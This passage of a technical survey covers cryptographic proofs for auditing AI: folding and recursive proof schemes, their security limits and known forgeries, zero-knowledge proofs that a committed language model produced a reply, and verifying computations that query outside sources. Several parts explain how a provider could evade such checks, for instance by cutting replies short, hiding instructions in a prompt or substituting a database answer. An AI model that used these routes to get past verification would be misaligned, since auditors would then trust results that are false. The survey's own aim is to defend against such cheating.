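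On a machine with 16 processor cores, Kothapalli and colleagues' prover took about one second for a step of a million constraints. The proof was as long as the step, roughly 60 megabytes. The prover can compress it to 8 or 9 kilobytes with a single succinct argument, which takes about 25 seconds. Checking the compressed proof takes about twice as much work as checking the uncompressed one. Compression also ends the chain, since nobody can fold another step into a compressed proof.

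Nova requires every step to run the same program. A training run may meet this condition, but a pipeline that filters data, trains a model and then tests it does not. SuperNova, a successor, allows a different program at each step, and HyperNova allows more general constraints. *NeutronNova* (2026) folds many statements at once and keeps the overhead constant.

Folding suits one prover better than several, because anyone who wants to extend the chain needs the folded private values. *Proof-Carrying Data via Holography Accumulation* (Paslis, Ràfols and Zacharakis, 2026) explains that folding takes less computation per step than full recursion but requires provers to store and send large private data, which full recursion avoids. If the data firm, the lab and the testing firm from the earlier example used Nova, the lab would have to send the testing firm a vector it had mixed its weights into,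 and Nova's uncompressed proofs do not hide such values. *LatticeBlindFold* (Dall'Ava, 2026) finds that in essentially every later folding scheme, even the messages exchanged during folding leak information about the private values. A single prover can avoid the problem by publishing only a compressed zero-knowledge proof.

### How long a chain the security proofs cover

Extracting a long history can take too much computation, because in most constructions the extractor for each step runs the extractor for the step after it. Chiesa, Guan and colleagues (2023) quantify this growth in *Security Bounds for Proof-Carrying Data from Straightline Extractors*. If extraction turns a prover of size *n* into an extractor of size *n*ᶜ, a history of depth *d* needs an extractor of size *n* to the power *c*ᵈ. With *n* = 1,000 and *c* = 2, a history of depth five needs an extractor of size 10⁹⁶.

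For this reason the usual security proofs cover only chains of constant length. Bitansky and colleagues avoid the limit by assuming more about how fast the extractor runs. Lee and Seo calculate in *On the Security of Nova Recursive Proof System* that Nova's extraction time at least doubles with each step. Nova's original security proof therefore does not cover even 128 steps at the common 128-bit security level, whereas a chain that added every new Ethereum block would need about 6,000 steps a day.

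No known attack on Nova exploits the length of a chain. But Lee and Seo built a variant, Ephemeral-Nova, that is provably secure for short chains and forgeable for long ones. They added a redundant calculation to each step, *Y* ← *Y*²ᵅ·*A* mod *q*, where the prime *q* equals 2ᵏα + 1, *Y* starts at 1, and *A* is either 1 or a random-looking number. For fewer than *k* steps, *Y* = 1 almost always means that every *A* so far was 1. In longer chains, the early values of *A* no longer affect *Y*. With *k* = 2 and α = 1, for example, *q* is 5 and each step squares *Y* and multiplies it by *A*. If the first *A* is 2 and the rest are 1, *Y* becomes 2, then 4, then 16, which is 1 modulo 5, so checking that *Y* = 1 no longer detects the irregular first step.

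A security proof for short chains doesn't guarantee that long ones are secure, even when the scheme looks sound. Lee and Seo later proved Nova secure for long chains in the algebraic group model, which requires an attacker who outputs a curve point to also show how to compute it from known points. Real attackers don't have to do this, so the result is weaker than a proof without the model, but it covers the chain lengths that people use.

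Chiesa and colleagues obtained a stronger result for arguments with a straightline extractor, which runs the prover only once and reads the witness from its oracle queries, as with the signature cards of 2010. Let κ be the probability that a cheating prover who makes *Q* queries succeeds. Earlier analyses of such schemes allowed this probability to grow with the number *N* of proofs in the history, up to *N*·κ for a single argument. The new bound is

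κ(PCD) ≤ κ(single argument)

The security proof runs the cheating prover once and rebuilds the history backwards from the final message. If the history breaks the predicate, the search reaches a node where the verifier accepts the proof although the recovered witness is invalid. The proof at that node is a forgery of a single argument, so forging a chain is at least as hard as forging one argument. Suppose a single argument fails with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the history contains 2³⁰ proofs. The earlier bound on the chain's failure probability was 2⁻⁷⁰, and the new one is 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

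They apply this to STARKs, a family of arguments that use only hash functions, and find

κ ≤ *Q*·κ(IOP) + 4*Q*²/2^λ

Here λ is the length of the hash in bits, and κ(IOP) is the error of the interactive protocol behind the argument. For an attacker who can compute 2⁸⁰ hashes, the second term is 2⁻⁹⁴ if λ = 256. If λ were 160, the term would be 4, and the bound would guarantee nothing because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

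Practitioners had already been choosing parameters as if a chain were as secure as a single argument, and the theorem partly justifies this. It does not extend to Nova, because Nova's extractor needs three runs of the prover with different challenges. Even for STARKs, the justification is partly a conjecture, because the theorem assumes idealised hash functions.

### From random oracles to real hash functions

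In the folding example, a verifier chose *r* after the prover had committed to the cross term *T*. A proof that anyone can check later has no verifier to make that choice, so the Fiat–Shamir transform uses a hash instead, setting *r* = H(both statements, commitment to *T*). A prover who changes *T* gets a new, unpredictable *r*, and so can cheat only by trying different values of *T* until one happens to work.

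This is provably secure if H is a random oracle. In a chain, however, the circuit for the next step has to recompute *r*, so it must contain H, and no circuit can contain a random oracle. Designers therefore prove folding secure with the oracle, then replace the oracle with a real hash function and assume that folding remains secure. Kothapalli and colleagues state this assumption and describe the resulting security as heuristic.

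Chiesa and colleagues face the same obstacle, because succinct PCD probably cannot exist with a plain random oracle. They analyse a version in which every proof lists all the hash queries and answers behind it, and the verifier checks that list directly. These proofs grow with the chain, which makes them impractical. Chiesa and colleagues conjecture that attacks on the practical version are no more effective than attacks on this one.

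In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that the assumption can fail for a standard proof system. Their attack targets an argument based on GKR, a well-known protocol that checks a circuit layer by layer. The verifier compares the claimed output with the real one at a single random point, and under Fiat–Shamir a hash of the prover's commitment determines that point. The attack uses a circuit that computes this hash itself, so the circuit can find the point and produce a wrong output that agrees with the right one there. This works for any choice of hash function. The paper also shows that for any program and any desired output, an attacker can write a second program that behaves identically on every input, yet the verifier will accept a proof that it produces the desired output.

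In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier finds the result theoretically exciting but does not expect practical attacks, because the situations it exploits are "still highly contrived". This is fair for programs written by an honest party, but in an audit the lab may write the scoring script or the training code, and it would have a motive to contrive a program that allows the attack. An outside reviewer would have to read the exact program behind the proof, since testing its behaviour would not reveal the flaw.

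One defence is to use a hash function too complex for the circuit to compute. Recursive proofs cannot use this defence, because each step has to compute the hash to check the previous step. Symphony (Chen, 2025) avoids this conflict by using folding in a way that keeps hash functions out of the circuit. Existing chains would have to be redesigned to use it.

### Errors in code

The most serious known failure of a folding system came from a programming error. Kothapalli and colleagues' paper described Nova on a single curve, but their software used a cycle of two curves for speed. The two-curve version existed only as code, and nobody had proved it secure. In *Revisiting the Nova Proof System on a Cycle of Curves*, Nguyen, Boneh and Setty (2023) used a flaw in it to forge a proof for 2⁷⁵ rounds of MinRoot, a function designed to be slow to compute. The forgery took 116 milliseconds, while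 the honest computation would take over a million years at a billion rounds per second.

With two curves, each circuit has to pass its state and running statement to the next circuit on the same curve, but a circuit on the other curve runs in between. The sending circuit therefore attaches a hash as an authentication tag, which the middle circuit forwards unchanged. zkSecurity explains that the final proof contained an unnecessary statement, and the verifier checked a tag in that statement instead of the tag that mattered. An attacker could therefore make up values that the verifier accepted as authenticated. Nguyen and colleagues removed the extra statement, made the verifier check both tags and proved the new version secure. The new version also runs faster, and the Nova software now uses it.

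They also found a milder problem. An attacker who has a proof of one statement can make a proof of a related statement without knowing the witness. In an audit, an outsider might use this to turn a lab's proof into a proof of a claim the lab never made. Abdolmaleki and colleagues later defined protection against such tampering for PCD. They proved that constructions based on accumulation have this protection if the argument used at each step has it and the accumulator meets some further conditions.

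The program inside a proof can also be faulty. Google had published a zero-knowledge proof that it had an efficient quantum circuit for adding points on an elliptic curve, the main operation in a quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. The program inside the proof simulated the circuit and counted its operations. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how Trail of Bits used bugs in that simulator, including a way to bypass one of its counters, to produce an accepted proof with better figures than Google's. The proof system worked correctly, so the simulator was what needed fixing.

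### Elliptic curves, hashes and lattices

Every scheme also needs a mathematical problem that attackers cannot solve. For Nova and its relatives, the problem is the discrete logarithm on an elliptic curve, which means finding *k* given a point *P* and its multiple *kP*. Someone who could solve it could open one Pedersen commitment to many different vectors, and then choose the cross term after seeing *r*. A large enough quantum computer would solve it with Shor's 1994 algorithm.

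| Basis | Schemes | Problem that must be hard | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves | The 2014 two-curve construction, Halo, the 2021 accumulation scheme, Nova, SuperNova, HyperNova, NeutronNova | Discrete logarithms or related problems | Breaks soundness |
| Hash functions | Recursive STARKs, Fractal, Plonky2, Arc, WARP | Finding collisions | No known break at adequate hash lengths |
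| Lattices | LatticeFold, LatticeFold+, Neo, SuperNeo, Cyclo, ProtogaLattice, Symphony, Lova | Finding short vectors that satisfy given equations | No known break of the general problem; a 2026 algorithm solves certain structured cases |

The elliptic-curve and lattice schemes also use hash functions for their challenges, so the assumption about Fiat–Shamir applies to nearly the whole table.

Hash-based systems are the more widely used of the two alternatives to elliptic curves. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* promotes the firm's own lattice system but states that essentially all production deployments aimed at post-quantum security have used hashes. *PCC* (2026), a design for anonymous credentials, also builds its recursive proofs on hashes for post-quantum security.

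Hashes are hard to fold, however. Adding two Merkle roots does not give the root of the summed data, so the verifier has to spot-check many positions, which makes the circuit for each step large. Some earlier hash-based schemes were also secure only up to a fixed depth, but Arc (2024) has no such limit. WARP (Bünz, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025) also allows unlimited depth, and is the first accumulation scheme in which the prover's work grows linearly with the size of the step while the verifier's grows only logarithmically.

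Lattice commitments, like Pedersen commitments, can be added together. The committer multiplies a vector of small whole numbers by a public matrix and reduces the result modulo *q*. The commitment binds the committer to the vector only if the entries are small, because large vectors with the same commitment are easy to find. Each fold multiplies one vector by *r* and adds it to another, which makes the entries larger, so the prover must keep proving that they are still small. Osadnik (2026), in *Improving LatticeFold+ with ℓ2-norm Checks*, identifies these range checks as the prover's main computational burden and proposes a kind that requires less computation.

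Researchers published several other lattice schemes in 2026. *Neo and SuperNeo* (Nguyen and Setty, 2026) reduced the work of committing to small numbers by making it proportional to the number of bits. *Cyclo* (Garreta, Lipmaa and colleagues, 2026) adopted that technique and reduced the range checks. *ProtogaLattice* (Balbás, Nitulescu and Plançon, 2026) replaced a many-round protocol that made the verifier's circuit very large in all the earlier schemes.

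Few complete chains have been measured. Deo and Tremblay Thibault (2026), in *Verifiable Bootstrapping from Lattice-based Folding*, built and timed the first one based on lattice folding, for a step used in computing on encrypted data. Their proofs were shorter than those of the best existing systems, but took much longer to make and check. Implementers can also choose insecure parameters. In April 2026 zkSecurity reported that three public implementations of LaBRADOR, a lattice-based argument, were broken. In the worst case soundness had fallen to a single bit, so a cheating prover would succeed about half the time. The parameters responsible would have been reasonable in many other lattice protocols.

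### The cryptography announcements of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. An internal Claude model found the results, and the proofs are machine-checked. Three papers support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,024, a typical quasi-polynomial formula gives 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and an exponential one gives 2¹⁰²⁴.

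The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US lattice standards for key exchange and digital signatures. The group expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography.

This is relevant to folding because most lattice schemes use structured lattices, whose matrices follow an algebraic pattern that makes them smaller to store and faster to multiply. SuperNeo, for example, relies on the Module-SIS problem, as does ML-DSA. The panel's verdict and NIST's continued confidence in its standards are mildly reassuring, but both apply to the standards' parameters. Folding schemes use other moduli and have to tolerate larger vectors, so their designers need to check the new algorithm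 against each parameter set. Fenzi, Knabenhans and colleagues designed Lova to work with unstructured lattices, so an attack that depends on the structure would not carry over to it directly.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are separate and concern algorithms now in use. Because the companies did not name the algorithms, nobody outside the group they informed can tell whether discrete logarithms on elliptic curves are affected. The announcement therefore gives no evidence about whether Nova is secure. The newer post-quantum standards, which the companies say are unaffected, use the SHA-2 and SHA-3 families of hash functions, so a serious break of either family would probably have affected them. Many recursive proof systems use hash functions such as Poseidon, which designers chose because they need few constraints. No NIST standard depends on Poseidon, and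 the companies' assurance does not cover it.

If discrete logarithms became easy to compute, anyone could forge and backdate Nova proofs, as with signatures. A proof shown to have been published before the break would still be good evidence, because its maker could not have used the attack. The break would harm secrecy less than soundness, because a Pedersen commitment with a random blinding term hides its contents even from an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms. The break would therefore not by itself reveal a lab's weights from commitments it had already published.

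## Proving what a model computed when it answers

A provider can prove that model M wrote an answer by committing to the model's weights and attaching a succinct argument to the answer. But proof systems work with exact equations between whole numbers, while a language model multiplies fractions, rounds them and takes exponentials. So the provider has to rewrite the model as such equations, a step called arithmetization.

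*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves what Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion weights, computed when it answered. Like most language models, Qwen2.5-32B is a transformer. It represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers and passes these lists through 64 similar layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, scores how relevant the token itself and every earlier token are to each token, then averages their information, weighted by those scores. The second part is a network that processes each token's list separately. Most of the arithmetic in both parts is matrix multiplication. The exceptions include softmax, which turns the scores into attention weights, and the activation function in the second part.

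The provider commits to the weights once, when it releases the model, and every later proof refers to that commitment.

### Turning fractions into integers

To avoid fractions, the provider chooses a small unit, such as 1/64, and stores each number as a whole number of units. A weight of 0.30 becomes 19 and an input of 1.70 becomes 109. Their product is 2,071 in units of 1/4,096, or about 0.506, compared with the exact answer of 0.51. To get back to units of 1/64, the model divides by 64 and rounds, which gives 32.

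Rounding is not an equation, so the prover supplies a quotient *q* and a remainder *r*, and the constraints require

2,071 + 32 = 64*q* + *r*, with *r* between 0 and 63

The added 32 makes the division round to the nearest whole number. Only *q* = 32 and *r* = 55 satisfy both conditions. Without the limit on *r*, the prover could also use *q* = 31 and *r* = 119, which would let it choose how to round.

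The equations hold only modulo a prime *p*, which gives a prover another way to cheat. Modulo 7, for example, 3 × 5 = 1 is true. Sable uses a prime just below 2³¹ because processors handle numbers of that size quickly. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers stays below 2²⁹, but other quantities could exceed *p* and wrap around. Solberg therefore bounds every quantity and proves that no equation can wrap. Earlier systems used primes of about 256 bits, which leave ample room but slow every multiplication.

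### Matrix products and the sum-check protocol

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published the sum-check protocol in 1990. It lets a verifier check a long sum by evaluating a formula at one random point. Suppose the prover claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Number the rows and columns 0 and 1, and write each matrix as a formula that produces its entries:

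- *A*(*x*, *k*) = 1 + 2*x* + *k*
- *B*(*k*, *y*) = 5 + 2*k* + *y*
- *C*(*x*, *y*) = 19 + 24*x* + 3*y* + 4*xy*

For example, *A*(1, 0) = 3 is the first entry of the second row. The formulas also have values at points that correspond to no entry, and the rule for multiplying matrices still holds there:

*C*(*x*, *y*) = *A*(*x*, 0)·*B*(0, *y*) + *A*(*x*, 1)·*B*(1, *y*)

The check then runs as follows:

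1. The verifier picks random values, say *x* = 2 and *y* = 3. The formula for *C* gives *C*(2, 3) = 100.
2. The prover sends the polynomial *g*(*k*) = *A*(2, *k*)·*B*(*k*, 3) = 40 + 18*k* + 2*k*². The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
3. The verifier picks a random *k*, say 4, and checks that *g*(4) = 144 equals *A*(2, 4)·*B*(4, 3) = 9 × 16.

Now suppose the prover claims that the last entry of *C* is 51. Then *C*(2, 3) becomes 106, and the prover needs a polynomial with *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 106. It might send 43 + 18*k* + 2*k*², which passes step 2. At *k* = 4 this polynomial gives 147, but the product is still 144. Two different quadratic polynomials agree in at most two places, so at most two values of *k* would let this cheat succeed. Sable draws such challenges from about 2¹²⁴ values.

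*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version for larger matrices, which pads each dimension with zeros to a power of two. A sum over 5,120 terms becomes a sum over 8,192 (2¹³) terms, and the prover repeats step 2 for 13 rounds, halving the number of terms each time. The prover has already multiplied the matrices to run the model, and its extra work grows only with the number of entries in *A* and *B*.

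Step 3 requires one value of *A* and one of *B*. If *B* holds weights, the prover supplies its value with a proof that it matches the published commitment. This must be a polynomial commitment, which lets the prover prove the value of such a formula at any point. If *A* came from an earlier step of the model, its value becomes the next claim to prove. The proof therefore starts at the answer and works back to the prompt.

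### Softmax and activations by table lookup

Softmax gives the score *s*ⱼ the weight exp(*s*ⱼ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Exponentials are awkward to write as equations, so the designer publishes a table of precomputed values. Sable subtracts each score from the largest one and looks up the difference. Suppose the table maps *d* to 1,024·exp(−*d*/100), rounded, and the scores are 300, 231 and 70. The differences are 0, 69 and 230, for which the table gives 1,024, 514 and 103. Their sum is 1,641, so the weights are about 0.62, 0.31 and 0.06. Another table replaces the division by the sum, and a third holds the activation function.

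The prover then has to show that every pair of input and output it used is in the table. A random combination first turns each pair into a single number. Let *a*ᵢ be the numbers the prover looked up, *v* the numbers in the table, and *m*ᵥ how often the prover claims to have used *v*. The verifier checks at a random *Z* that

Σ 1/(*Z* − *a*ᵢ) = Σ *m*ᵥ/(*Z* − *v*)

If the table holds 1, 4 and 9 and the prover looked up 4, 4 and 9, both sides equal 2/(*Z* − 4) + 1/(*Z* − 9). If it looked up 5 instead of one of the 4s, the left side contains 1/(*Z* − 5), which has no match on the right, and the two sides differ for almost every *Z*. The prover uses further sum-checks to show that the sums are correct.

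This argument can fail if a proof contains *p* or more lookups. A false value that occurs exactly *p* times contributes *p*/(*Z* − *a*), which is 0 modulo *p*, so it disappears from the sum. Sable makes about 108 billion lookups for 4,096 tokens, and *p* is about 2.1 billion. Solberg therefore divides the lookups into 103 groups, each smaller than *p*, and checks each group separately.

Lookups can take much of the proving time because every token attends to every earlier one. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves a model's score on inputs chosen by an auditor, softmax took 56–64% of the proving time for 512 tokens.

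### What an accepted proof establishes

An accepted proof shows that the reply is exactly what Sable's integer version of the model produces from the stated prompt, the committed weights and a stated random seed, and that the reply ends where the stopping rule ends it. If the proof didn't cover the stopping rule, a provider could cut an answer short and still prove it, because any opening part of a valid reply would also be valid.

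The seed depends on a random number from the customer, so the provider cannot rerun the model until it gets a reply it prefers. The provider can still refuse to answer until the customer sends a number that produces such a reply, and Solberg suggests that customers count refusals. Customers also have to get the commitment from an independent source, or recompute it if the weights are public. They have to see the whole input too, because a provider could otherwise add hidden instructions to the prompt and prove that the model gave its reply to the longer text.

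Other systems prove less about each reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that the model produced a response. According to Solberg, each proof by default covers one token, the most likely continuation of the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser criterion. FlashProve does not check random sampling or detect when the provider has cut a reply short.

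### Rounding and "the same model"

Providers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions affects the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the format keeps only about seven significant digits. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The order can change with the software or with the number of requests the provider handles at once, so the same weights can give different replies to the same prompt. The order doesn't affect integer addition, which is one reason Sable proves *F* and not the original model.

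Solberg found that *F* and the original model ranked the same next token as most likely at 86.3% of positions in Wikipedia text. Two standard 8-bit versions of the model agreed with the original at 95.5% and 93.9% of positions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, *F* scored 81.8% and the original 83.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 88.0% and 88.6%. *F* is therefore nearly as capable as the original, but its replies will often differ in wording, since one different token can change everything after it.

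A proof about *F* is no evidence about a reply that came from the original, so the provider has to serve *F*. Solberg's software for serving *F* generates text slightly faster than a standard 8-bit version when it handles one request at a time, but at 79% of that version's speed when it handles 32 at once. A regulator who has tested the original would also have to test *F*, because results for one model do not automatically hold for the other.

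Computing the relevance scores from 12-bit instead of 8-bit numbers removed 37% of the difference in how well the models predict text. Solberg estimates that this extra precision would increase proving time by 30% for 4,096 tokens and by 68% for 16,384.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proves replies produced by a provider's ordinary floating-point software. Song calibrated the check on five models, and it rejected no honest results, which suggests that it accepts a range of values. If so, a cheating provider could change each value within that range, and the guarantee depends on how much those small changes can add up to. The work is at an early stage. Proving a run of a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU, and the security argument for keeping the weights secret in this version is incomplete.

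### Measured costs

Early systems proved the computations of much smaller models. zkCNN (2021) used sum-check for image classifiers, and ZKML (2024) compiled models into general-purpose proof circuits. zkLLM (2024) was the first to reach 13 billion weights. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) made the equations for non-linear functions more compact, and DeepProve (2025) proved whole replies from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collected figures for many of these systems. The table combines these figures with Solberg's measurements and a figure for ZKTorch from *DiFR* (2025).

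| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 13 billion weights | One A100 GPU | 0.39 s | Under 200 kB | – |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | About 0.68 s | – | – |
| ZKTorch (2025) | Llama-2, 7 billion | – | 2,646 s | – | – |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | 0.34 s | – | 1–3.7 s |
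| zkAgent | GPT-2 | CPU server | 0.30 s | – | – |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 0.023 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | One H100 GPU | 0.009 s | 18.8 MB | – |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 0.019 s | 4.4–7.9 MiB | – |

The rows differ in hardware, text length and security level, so only large gaps between their figures are meaningful. The Attestable figures come from the company's own blog. They are plausible, since Sable is about as fast, but noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the company labels them alpha results.

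ZKTorch is by far the slowest. It is a general-purpose compiler that merges proofs by accumulation, while the faster systems use methods designed for transformers. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses recursion to produce constant-size proofs for a version of the DeepSeek model. Sable's proofs are large and would need something similar before a provider could send one with every reply. Solberg has built the part of a recursive prover that handles hashing and estimates that it would add about 6% to the proving time, but the rest does not exist yet.

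Proving 4,096 tokens with Sable takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Across three text lengths and batch sizes, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running *F* with Solberg's own software. It takes about 90 times as long as running it on a standard 8-bit server. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. The overhead for zkLLM was in the thousands. Its proof of a pass over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds, while the pass itself takes roughly 5 × 10¹³ operations, which an A100 can do in well under a second.

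Proving a 2,000-token reply with zkLLM would take about 13 minutes, plus the time to prove how the model chose each token. Once the reply exists, the prover can feed the whole text into the model and compute every position in one pass. *DiFR* repeats a much more pessimistic estimate of 18 days for the proof and another 23 days for commitments. That estimate multiplies the time for a single pass by 2,000, even though the prover needs only one pass and the provider commits to the weights only once.

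An overhead of 41 to 95 times is still too high for most commercial replies. But the provider can prove a reply after sending it, so it could sign every reply and prove only those that an auditor later picks at random. Proving one in a thousand would require about 4–10% more computation. This would catch a provider that used a cheaper model for everyone, though probably not one that cheated on a handful of replies.

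Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and each one reveals a few random parts of an encoded copy of the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct the model, so Sable suits only models with public weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. Its developers also proved the protocol secure in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They tested the actual programs but did not prove them secure, and the serious flaw in Nova was in its code.

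Some methods reduce the work by checking only part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all intermediate values and then opens those along a path through the network. For Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needs 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. The lighter method gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof because it assumes more about how a provider would cheat. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of the layers and was run only once on a model with 70 billion weights. If a provider falsifies one of 80 layers and the verifier samples eight, the chance of catching it is only one in ten.

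### When the system consults outside sources

In a proof of inference, everything the model reads counts as input. If an assistant searches a database halfway through a reply, the search result is more input tokens, and the proof is valid whether or not the database returned that text.

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 queries before deciding whether to release a payment. One query asks whether the recipient is on a sanctions list, and the true answer is yes. A cheating prover substitutes "no" and changes nothing else. The assistant then releases a payment it would have blocked, although every step of its own computation is correct. A verifier can detect the substitution only by repeating that query, and if it repeats ten queries at random, it has a 1% chance of including the right one.

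Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2024 that no succinct argument can cover arbitrary computations that make outside queries if the verifier makes far fewer queries than the computation did. This remains true even if the prover and verifier exchange messages.

*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) describes two situations in which a short proof is still possible. The paper calls any outside source, such as a database, tool or person, an oracle. It builds on research into supervising AI systems. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras developed versions in 2024 that are efficient for both the debaters and the judge. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) replaced the debaters with one prover that exchanges messages with the verifier, and restricted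 the guarantee to computations that a few false answers cannot change. Goldwasser and Kalai make such proofs non-interactive and allow the prover to update them as the computation continues, as in IVC.

### Robust computations

A "purported execution" obeys every rule of the program but may use any answers to its queries, true or false. A computation is ε-robust on an input if the claimed result is correct, or if every purported execution τ that reaches it satisfies

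(false answers in τ) ≥ ε × (queries in τ)

Suppose a system asks human reviewers a yes-or-no question about each of a million records and reports the majority answer. If the reviewers answer "no" 600,000 times and "yes" 400,000 times, a cheating prover has to falsify at least 100,001 answers to report "yes", so ε is 0.1.

The verifier can then check a random sample by asking the reviewers again. Each check has at least a 10% chance of finding a false answer, so *k* independent checks all miss with probability at most 0.9ᵏ. This bound is about 35% for 10 checks, 1% for 44, and below 2⁻¹²⁸ for 843. Goldwasser and Kalai use λ/ε checks, where λ is the security parameter, so λ = 128 and ε = 0.1 give 1,280 checks. The number would be the same for a billion records. But in the payment example ε is 0.001, so the formula gives 128,000 checks for only 1,000 answers.

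The prover must not know which answers the verifier will check, or it could falsify the rest. Goldwasser and Kalai's scheme chooses the positions to check during setup and hides them in the public parameters. The prover hashes a record of the whole computation, including a table of all oracle queries and answers, and proves that every step and table entry is consistent with this record. The verifier uses a private key to extract the table entries at the hidden positions from the proof, then sends those queries to the oracle and compares the answers.

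The security proof is difficult because the extracted entries may not belong to one consistent execution. Goldwasser and Kalai therefore assign each state of the computation a number, the fewest false answers needed to reach it. This number starts at 0 and must reach at least ε times the number of queries for the result to be false. A correct step never increases it, and a false answer increases it by at most 1. From this they show that each additional hidden check multiplies a cheating prover's chance of success by at most 1 − ε, apart from a negligible term. The proof assumes that learning with errors, the lattice problem of solving equations with small errors added, is very hard even for attackers who can query the oracle.

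Only someone with the private key can check such a proof, so it is of little use as a public certificate. The guarantee also assumes that the prover sees only the public parameters. If the prover could submit many proofs and learn which ones failed, it could put one false answer in each and gradually find the hidden positions. The verifier would have to keep its decisions secret or change the key regularly.

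A proof that the prover updates after every step needs a stronger condition, because each intermediate state must also be robust. In the majority vote, the final result is robust but the running count is not. After 1,000 records, for example, a single false answer is enough to change a count of 412 "yes" answers to 413.

### The limit on public checking

Goldwasser and Kalai also prove that robustness alone is not enough for some kinds of public checking. They consider non-interactive arguments for general robust computations, where the setup makes no oracle queries and the prover may choose its claim after seeing the public parameters. No such argument is secure if the parameters are much shorter than the input and the verifier is deterministic and makes far fewer queries than the computation, even if the proof can be any length.

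Their counterexample is a majority vote. Suppose all of a million answers are 1, and an honest prover makes a proof that the majority is 1. A deterministic public verifier reads, say, 1,280 of the answers, and anyone can work out which answers it reads. If all the others are changed to 0, the verifier still reads the same 1,280 answers and accepts the same proof, but the majority is now 0. The claim is also robustly false, since reaching a majority of 1 would require falsifying almost 500,000 answers.

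Completing the argument requires fixing the oracle's answers before anyone generates the parameters. The method is to prepare a separate input for each possible parameter string, which is possible only if the parameters are short. The result does not cover verifiers that make random choices.

### Signed answers

The oracle can sign each answer together with the query, and the program inside the proof can also verify every signature. Anyone can then check the finished proof without querying the oracle, even if a single answer decides the result. To cheat in the payment example, the prover would have to forge the database's signature on "not listed".

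As in the hearsay problem, proving that suitable signatures exist is not enough. Goldwasser and Kalai therefore use proofs from which an extractor can recover the signature, so that a successful cheat would yield a forgery. They consider this part of their work mainly conceptual because the techniques were already known. Chiesa and Tromer's signature cards also signed data, but the cards supplied random challenges for the proof system, whereas these signatures cover the outside information that the application uses. The constructions for robust computations and for signed answers are both theoretical, with no measurements of the computing resources they require.

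A signature shows who gave an answer, but not that the answer is true. Allen and colleagues make the same point about services that feed web data to blockchains. Such a service can show that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that it is raining. The hidden checks in the robust case have the same limit, because the verifier compares the prover's record with what the oracle returns. If the sanctions list is out of date, both methods will certify the wrong decision.

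Goldwasser and Kalai assume that an oracle always gives the same answer to the same query, but a human reviewer may answer differently from one day to the next. A prover could ask several times and use whichever answer it prefers, and the signature on that answer would be genuine. For a database, Goldwasser and Kalai suggest including a version number in the query. Human reviewers could number their answers and publish them in a ledger, so that an auditor can see how often the prover asked.

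## Proving how a model was trained

A proof of inference shows that the committed weights produced an answer, but not how the company obtained those weights. To show that M came from D, the company has to prove the training run. Allen and colleagues consider this substantially harder than proving inference because training takes a long time, carries state from each step to the next and often involves random choices.

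### The training step as a compliance predicate

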